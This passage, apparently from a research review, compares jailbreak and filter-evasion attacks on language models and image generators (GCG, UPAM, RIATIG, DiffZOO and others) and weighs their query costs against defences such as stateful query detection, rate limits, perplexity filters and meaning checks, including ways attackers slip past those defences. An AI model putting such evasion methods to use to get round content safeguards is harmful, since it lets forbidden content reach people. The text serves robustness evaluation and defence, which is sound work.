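The top eight methods use an exact gradient to choose which tokens to test. The next two blend tokens, and the best method without a gradient ranks 22nd. Its loss of 10.51 is very poor. If the loss is an average per token, as its size suggests, a model that assigned equal probability to 32,000 tokens would have a slightly lower loss of 10.4.

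An exact gradient can be extremely valuable, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, and how a method uses its gradient evidently matters about as much as whether it has one. The Gumbel-softmax attack has exact gradients but ranks below LLS. GCG and AutoPrompt both use the gradient to choose tokens, yet they differ by nearly five points.

This task probably exaggerates the advantage gradients would have over gradient-free search on image prompts. When the target is a string of random tokens, there's no reason to prefer one replacement over another before testing them. Someone looking for another way to describe a teddy bear can start with "plush" or ask a language model for suggestions. DiffZOO's random version got its suggestions from BERT and came close to the full method. *Claudini* also removed the prompt templates and special starting texts that PRS was designed to use, and warns that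 a low rank may not mean a method is weak in its original setting.

Tuning also changes how the methods rank. A standard tuning program, with 100 trials for each method, lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost as low as that of the best untuned method. The best algorithms written by the AI agents reached 1.85, and one of them builds on ADC, which blends tokens. The lead of token-by-token methods may therefore partly reflect how much researchers had refined them. *Claudini* concludes that researchers who propose a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older ones, which would also apply to comparisons with SneakyPrompt. It also cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke a series of defences for language models.

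### How accurate the gradient has to be

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested what happens when a cheap prediction takes the place of an exact gradient. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from these numbers,

$$\hat g = A\,h + b,$$

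where $h$ is the hidden state, and $A$ and $b$ come from examples with known gradients. This makes the backward pass unnecessary during an attack. It still requires access to the model's hidden states, so it isn't a black-box method, but it shows how much accuracy an attack needs.

In one set of experiments, the attack changed the prompt's embeddings directly by following the gradient. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, after one step and after ten.

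| Model | One step, exact | One step, predicted | Ten steps, exact | Ten steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

The accuracy of the gradient matters. With exact gradients, the search succeeded two to three times as often with ten steps as with one, but with predicted gradients the extra steps helped on only one of the three models. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors add up from step to step.

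The second set of experiments used GCG, which tests real tokens. The predicted gradient only determined which replacements GCG tested, and GCG still measured the real loss before accepting one. For comparison, Ciosek and colleagues added strings of random tokens to the requests, without any search. The table covers HarmBench and a second collection, JailbreakBench.

| Model and test | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random tokens |
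|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

The predicted gradient did as well as the exact one, within measurement uncertainty. On Qwen3-4B, both versions of GCG had low success rates, 5.0% and 4.4% on HarmBench and 0% on JailbreakBench. The predicted gradient was therefore good enough for choosing replacements to test, even though it worked poorly when an attack simply followed it.

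This may be because a rough gradient is enough to make a good shortlist. Or the shortlist may hardly matter, because GCG tests so many replacements that it would find a good one anyway. The random tokens don't help decide between these explanations, since they involve no search. Ciosek and colleagues say so in a footnote. The right comparison would run GCG with a random shortlist and measure the real loss as usual.

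The contrast between the two tables matters for black-box methods because PLA and UPAM follow their estimates directly, as the attacks on embeddings do, without testing each proposed step first. An inaccurate estimate should therefore hurt them more than it would hurt a search that measures every change. The substitution attack by Berger and colleagues does measure its changes, and its gradient estimates added little to simpler searches.

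Some methods use the word "gradient" only as an analogy. In a "textual gradient" method, a language model criticises the results of a prompt in words, and the method revises the prompt accordingly. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) finds that such methods often improve prompts, but that the gradient analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

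### The missing experiment

A proper test would keep the source of candidate prompts, the loss and the number of queries the same, and change only how the method uses the losses it measures. This is easier than it sounds for a prompt rewriter, because zeroth-order gradient estimation and simple random search work in similar ways.

In each round, SPSA tests two altered rewriters that lie in opposite directions from the current one. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the losses are 0.58 and 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update moves every parameter by

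$$0.5 \times \frac{0.62 - 0.58}{2 \times 0.1} = 0.1$$

in the direction of the better rewriter. This is exactly where the better rewriter already is. A random search that tested the same two rewriters and kept the one with the lower loss would end up at the same point. If the losses had been 0.58 and 0.60, SPSA would have moved half as far, while the random search would have moved the full distance. With one random direction per round, the gradient estimate therefore adds only a variable step length and the possibility of combining several rounds.

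The experiment needs at least four versions of the same rewriter, with the same language model, target pictures and starting prompts.

| Version | What it does with the two losses | What its gap to the full method measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | estimates a gradient and reuses earlier steps | – |
| Keep the better | adopts the rewriter with the lower loss | the value of the gradient estimate |
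| Coin toss | takes a step of the same length in a random direction | the value of any feedback |
| No training | uses all its queries on prompts from the untrained rewriter | the value of training |

The coin-toss version is particularly useful for PLA. It would keep the restart and the reuse of earlier steps, so it would show how well repeated attempts work without learning from the generated images. A score near 95% would mean the gradient had contributed almost nothing, while a score near SneakyPrompt's 23% would make Lyu and colleagues' explanation look much stronger.

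The same applies to word substitution. DiffZOO's random version, a greedy search and a beam search should each get as many queries as DiffZOO, and the greedy and beam searches should use the same candidate words. Random choice is the simplest alternative to a gradient but not necessarily the best, so a beam search that beat DiffZOO with equal queries would be more informative than a random search that lost to it.

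A fair comparison has to include training queries and refused requests in the query count. Success rates should be given at several query budgets, because a method that starts slowly may overtake the others with more queries. The final judge should be a different model from the one that supplies the loss, or the methods that follow the loss most closely will have an unfair advantage.

The test would also need more prompts than Dang and colleagues or Lyu and colleagues used. Neither group used more than 100 per concept. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 49.8% and 58.3%, each version would need roughly 540 prompts if the versions used separate sets, and probably fewer if they shared prompts. With 20 prompts per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more.

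## What each method costs, and what defences do to it

A substitution search needs new queries for every prompt, while a prompt rewriter uses most of its queries during training and very few afterwards. The rewriter's time per prompt therefore means little unless training is counted too. In the original UPAM paper, Peng and colleagues report about five seconds per prompt for the trained rewriter and roughly 300 to 590 seconds for the search methods, but this comparison leaves out the training time.

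### Finding the missing queries

The 2025 extension by Peng and colleagues reports training time and query counts, which the table gives for the DALL·E substitute and the harmless classes. The last row comes from the experiment in which UPAM optimises each prompt separately.

| Method | Training queries | Queries per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0 | 1,018 | 589 |
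| SneakyPrompt | 0 | 453 | 562 |
| RIATIG | 0 | 379 | 392 |
| UPAM | 173 | 1 | 5 |
| UPAM, pre-trained on open models | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| UPAM, one prompt at a time | 0 | 72 | 362 |

The original paper gave RIATIG's time as 302 seconds, but the total running times in the extension are consistent with 392 seconds. At the higher figure, up to 65% of RIATIG's searches could have reached the ten-minute limit, compared with up to about half at the lower one.

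The number of prompts at which training pays for itself is

$$n = \frac{Q_{train}}{q_{search} - q_{rewriter}},$$

where $Q_{train}$ is the number of training queries, and $q_{search}$ and $q_{rewriter}$ are the queries each method needs per prompt. Suppose training takes 20,000 queries, a search takes 100 per prompt and the rewriter takes one. Then $n$ is 20,000/99, or just over 202. After 202 prompts the search has used 20,200 queries and the rewriter 20,202, so training pays from the 203rd prompt.

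UPAM's own break-even point depends on whether the 173 queries are a total or an average for each training prompt. Peng and colleagues say they report averages per sample, which could mean 173 for each prompt. But their algorithm for the pre-trained version stops after a fixed number of rounds in total, which suggests that the figure is a total. The running times suggest that training used far more than 173 queries. Each query takes UPAM about five seconds, since LLaMA has to write the prompt first, so 173 queries would take less than 15 minutes. Training took 9.4 hours, long enough for about 6,700.

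If the total is 173, UPAM has used fewer queries than RIATIG by the end of the first prompt. If the total is nearer 6,700, its count falls below RIATIG's on the 18th. UPAM needs 88 prompts to save time overall, because RIATIG's queries take only about a second each. On the whole test set, which had about 120 prompts judging by the running times, UPAM took 9.6 hours including training and RIATIG took 13.1. Training therefore saved both queries and time whichever total is right, though it saved much less time than "five seconds against 300" suggests.

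The formula assumes that later prompts resemble the training prompts. A tester who moves from teddy bears to a subject that wasn't in the training prompts may have to train the rewriter again. The formula also counts attempts rather than successes, so a method that uses few resources per attempt but usually fails looks better than it should.

UPAM's version without training may be the better evidence that UPAM needs fewer queries. That version used 72 queries per prompt, while RIATIG used 375 in the same experiment and succeeded less often. It also took less time, but the difference was much smaller (362 seconds against 426).

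DiffZOO uses its estimated gradient for a substitution search, so it has to estimate the gradient again for every prompt. Dang and colleagues report that it took an average of 40.3 hours on nudity prompts, compared with 2.2 hours for random substitution. On violence prompts, the averages were 32.1 and 2.3 hours. The preprint doesn't define the average, but each figure probably covers all 100 prompts against one safeguard, because at 40.3 hours per prompt a single machine would have needed 168 days per safeguard.

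On that reading, DiffZOO took about 24 minutes per nudity prompt and random substitution about 80 seconds. Random substitution tries at most 48 prompts for each starting prompt and stops when one works. If each picture took the same time in both searches, DiffZOO used roughly 450 to 900 queries per prompt. The printed algorithm, read literally, could need nearly half a million queries for a 12-word prompt with 20 candidates per word, so the code presumably estimates slopes for only a few of its numbers at a time.

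Running times from different papers are hard to compare. SneakyPrompt took 562 seconds per prompt in the UPAM tests. In Dang and colleagues' tests it took about 22 seconds, if their average also covers 100 prompts. One likely reason is that the safeguards in the second tests never refused a prompt, so the search took less work.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

A service can look for signs of a search instead of judging each prompt alone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this because attacks tend to send long runs of very similar queries. The detector stores past queries and compares each new one with them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the usual response to a close match is to reject the query or ban the account. The paper also reports that one such detector,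 Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Those attacks altered pictures to fool a classifier, so the figure may not hold for prompts.

Both kinds of prompt search produce the series of similar queries that these detectors look for. Successive prompts in a substitution search often differ by a single word. During a rewriter's training, two slightly altered versions of it often write nearly the same sentence, and sometimes exactly the same one. Once trained, the rewriter sends only one query per prompt, so detection hinders it only during training, whereas it hinders a substitution search on every prompt.

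A detector also needs enough queries to work with. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that if a detector must store $k$ queries before it can examine a series, then $Q$ queries can trigger at most

$$D = \left\lfloor \frac{Q}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

detections, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $k = 50$, RIATIG's 379 queries could trigger up to seven detections and 173 training queries up to three. Ten queries can't trigger any.

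Lowering $k$ or the similarity threshold would catch shorter series but also flag more innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which look alike for harmless reasons. The problem is probably worse for image services, because people who don't like a picture routinely change a word or two and try again. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the service would ban about 100 innocent users for every attacker.

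*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that detectors that compare queries one pair at a time produce false alarms, and that attackers who adapt to these detectors can defeat them.

Boundary detection instead flags accounts that send many queries on which the classifier is nearly undecided, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection* explains. It might work particularly well against UPAM, because the first stage of UPAM's training is designed to settle close to the line between "pass" and "deny". The service has access to its own scores even if it never shows them to users. However, an attacker who has reached the boundary may be close to succeeding by the time the defence flags the account.

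Peng and colleagues claim "low query detection rates" in the abstract of their UPAM extension, but they counted queries and didn't run a detector. Their new version does most of its training on open image models and uses only ten queries to adapt to the target. It matched the right description for 23.4% of prompts on the DALL·E substitute, compared with 38.6% for the version trained entirely on the target. Moving the training elsewhere therefore reduced the rewriter's successes by about two-fifths, though the rewriter still did better than every search method in the table.

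A service that only counts queries can't detect training that happens on someone else's computer. To catch an attack that uses ten queries, it would need a limit that ordinary users reach in a few minutes. It would instead have to judge what each request asks for, or track how many of an account's requests it refuses. These conclusions are tentative because the target in these tests filtered prompts with a word list, and adapting to a stronger filter might take many more queries.

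### Rate limits and hidden scores

A rate limit slows every query equally, so it makes testers wait longer without changing the break-even point. At 50 requests an hour, a substitution search such as RIATIG, which uses 379 queries per prompt, would take almost eight hours for each one. A rewriter such as UPAM would have a long wait only during training, which would take between three and a half hours and five and a half days, depending on how many queries it really used. Each prompt after that would take about a minute.

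Dang and colleagues cut their tests of online services to 20 prompts per concept because of query limits and network delays. They then ran the tests on older, openly available versions of the models because the services might refuse to answer. This shows that limits inconvenience researchers, but not how much they would reduce a determined attacker's success rate.

Hiding scores hinders methods that need them, such as TextFooler, which ranks words by the classifier's probabilities. It does little against the attacks on image generators described earlier, because RIATIG, SneakyPrompt, PLA and UPAM all compute their own scores from the returned pictures. The service would have to withhold more pictures to remove that signal. Even that might not be enough if the filter is weak, since UPAM's first stage uses only pass/deny feedback and still matched about 23% of descriptions.

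### Random variation in responses

Noise does more damage to a gradient estimate than to a comparison of whole words. Suppose each measured loss has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tester estimates a slope from two points, one step of 0.01 in each direction. The errors in the two losses combine, and the formula divides them by twice the step:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 3.5.$$

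If the true slope is 2, the estimate has the wrong sign about 29% of the time. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.5 takes 50 pairs of queries. A larger step would need fewer pairs but has the drawbacks described earlier.

A substitution search compares scores directly, without dividing by a small step. In the film-review example, "slow" scored 0.66 and "tedious" 0.84. With the same noise in each score, the search would misorder them only about once in 200 comparisons. Noise matters more when the scores are close. If they were 0.66 and 0.69, the search would get the order wrong about a third of the time.

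Image generators already add noise of this kind. A service could add more by randomly varying its pass/deny decisions, but that may backfire. If a forbidden prompt has a 10% chance of getting through each time, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Random decisions would also blur the sharp boundary that leaves an ordinary gradient estimate at zero, which would give a rewriter something to learn from. Giving the same prompt the same answer every time avoids both problems.

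### Filters for unnatural text

Some searches produce made-up words, which a filter could detect by their high perplexity. Peng and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of prompts tested on the DALL·E substitute. UPAM's prompts averaged 641, RIATIG's 1,003, SneakyPrompt's 1,457 and TextFooler's 3,463. Perplexities were higher under a second language model, but the order was almost the same. A perplexity filter should therefore hinder searches that use word fragments more than rewriters that write whole sentences.

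Peng and colleagues didn't run such a filter, and the averages alone don't show how well one would work. RIATIG's average token is only about 1.6 times less probable than UPAM's, and individual prompts probably vary by much more. They also report no perplexity for the original captions, so it's unclear whether 641 would look suspicious. UPAM's prompts contain occasional misspellings, but ordinary users also misspell words and use unusual names, so a strict threshold would refuse some of their prompts too. The filter would rarely catch prompts from a search that swaps in ordinary words, as PGJ does.

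### Checks on meaning

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* measured how often an old version of Stable Diffusion produced forbidden pictures with different safeguards in place. The prompts in this first test were undisguised requests.

| Safeguard | All 14 categories | Explicit sexual content | Frightening images | Company logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.1% | 2.3% |
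| Text-meaning filter | about 25% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 62.7% |
| Image checker for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 83.7% | 73.7% |
| Q16 image checker | 51.0% | 83.4% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 2.3% |

(The benchmark prints an average of 17.0% for the text-meaning filter, but its results for the 14 categories average about 25%.)

The word list does best of the single filters, but it was written specifically for the benchmark's categories because existing lists missed too much. One image checker recognises sexual content and hardly anything else, while the other has roughly the opposite strengths. A service that installs only one image checker may therefore leave most categories almost unprotected.

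The ranking changes when attackers disguise their requests. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested five attacks and found that MMA-Diffusion, which builds made-up words, got past the word list in many categories. It did worst of the five against the text-meaning filter, because its prompts were still close to the forbidden meaning in the filter's vector space. Attacks that use a language model to find indirect descriptions did better against that filter. They include PGJ, which replaces words and phrases with lookalikes. All five attacks did better against the image checkers. Combining the filters helped but didn't stop the attacks completely.

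These results depend on whether a model still interprets the new wording as the forbidden content, more than on whether the method uses gradients or substitution. MMA-Diffusion, which uses exact gradients, has more trouble with a filter that checks meaning than PGJ, which uses substitution. Rewriters such as PLA and UPAM have an advantage to the extent that they can describe something indirectly, but UPAM's tests don't show how large that advantage is, because they combined an image checker with a prompt filter that only matched listed words.

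An image checker examines the generated picture, regardless of how the tester found the prompt. When Dang and colleagues added an image checker, DiffZOO's average success rate on nudity prompts fell from 68% to 48%, and random substitution's rate fell by about as much. Ring-A-Bell's rate fell further, from 65% to 34%, perhaps because it prepares its prompts without any feedback from the target. It is unclear from the preprint whether the checker was in place during the searches or only screened the finished pictures.

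### Retraining on found prompts

A defender can add successful adversarial prompts to the training data of a filter or an image model, but the results described earlier are mixed. The filter that Tian and colleagues trained on BSPA's output caught most of a new batch from the same method, but retraining BERT on TextFooler's results barely protected it from a fresh attack. Peng and colleagues warn that a retrained model tends to do poorly on kinds of adversarial prompt it hasn't seen. They also discuss making the image model forget harmful content, which requires a large collection of unsafe pictures and agreement on what counts as unsafe.

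Removing concepts from an image generator also lowers the quality of its images. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compared nine defences that change the generator or steer it during image generation. MACE, which retrains the generator to remove many concepts at once, was among the strongest in nearly every category, but it also damaged ordinary images more than most. The defences that avoid retraining gave little protection against copyrighted material.

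Peng and colleagues also suggest changing the filters frequently, though they don't test it. The break-even formula shows why this should hurt rewriters more. A substitution search starts again for each prompt, while a rewriter loses some of what it has learned whenever the filter changes. In the example with 20,000 training queries, if a filter change forced complete retraining before the 203rd prompt, training would never save queries overall. UPAM may break even by the 18th prompt, so the filters would have to change much more often to have the same effect, unless each change also increased the number of queries needed for training.

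### What a robustness report should state

A success rate from any of these tests is hard to use without knowing what access the tester had. Testers may call the target a black box whether they see scores, see only pictures, or know the target's text encoder, but they face a different problem in each case. Testers should also report which outside models supplied the pictures and scores, and whether the target uses the same ones.

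The query count should include training queries, refused requests and failed runs, and should keep totals separate from averages per prompt. One more sentence in the UPAM paper would resolve the uncertainty over its 173 queries. Queries to open models during pre-training should be reported separately, because they use computing time but the target's owner can't see them. Every result should also be compared with a random baseline that uses the same number of queries.

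People should judge at least a sample of the pictures. Dang and colleagues raised the threshold of their violence classifier from 0.5 to 0.95 because the lower value flagged too many innocent images. The automatic judge in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is 91.8% accurate on average, so it gets about one picture in 12 wrong, which is enough to hide small differences between attacks. *Patronus* (2025), which presents a defence for image generators, sets a better example. It uses five random seeds for each adversarial prompt and four human evaluators. It also reports how often the defence reacts to harmless prompts, because otherwise a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score.

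Finally, the targets should include current image models with the safeguards that real services use. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that more capable generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream, produced forbidden content more often when asked directly, probably because they follow instructions better. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Dang and colleagues attacked, was among the least risky of the eight models tested. An attack that fails because this version can't draw the scene might succeed on a newer model.
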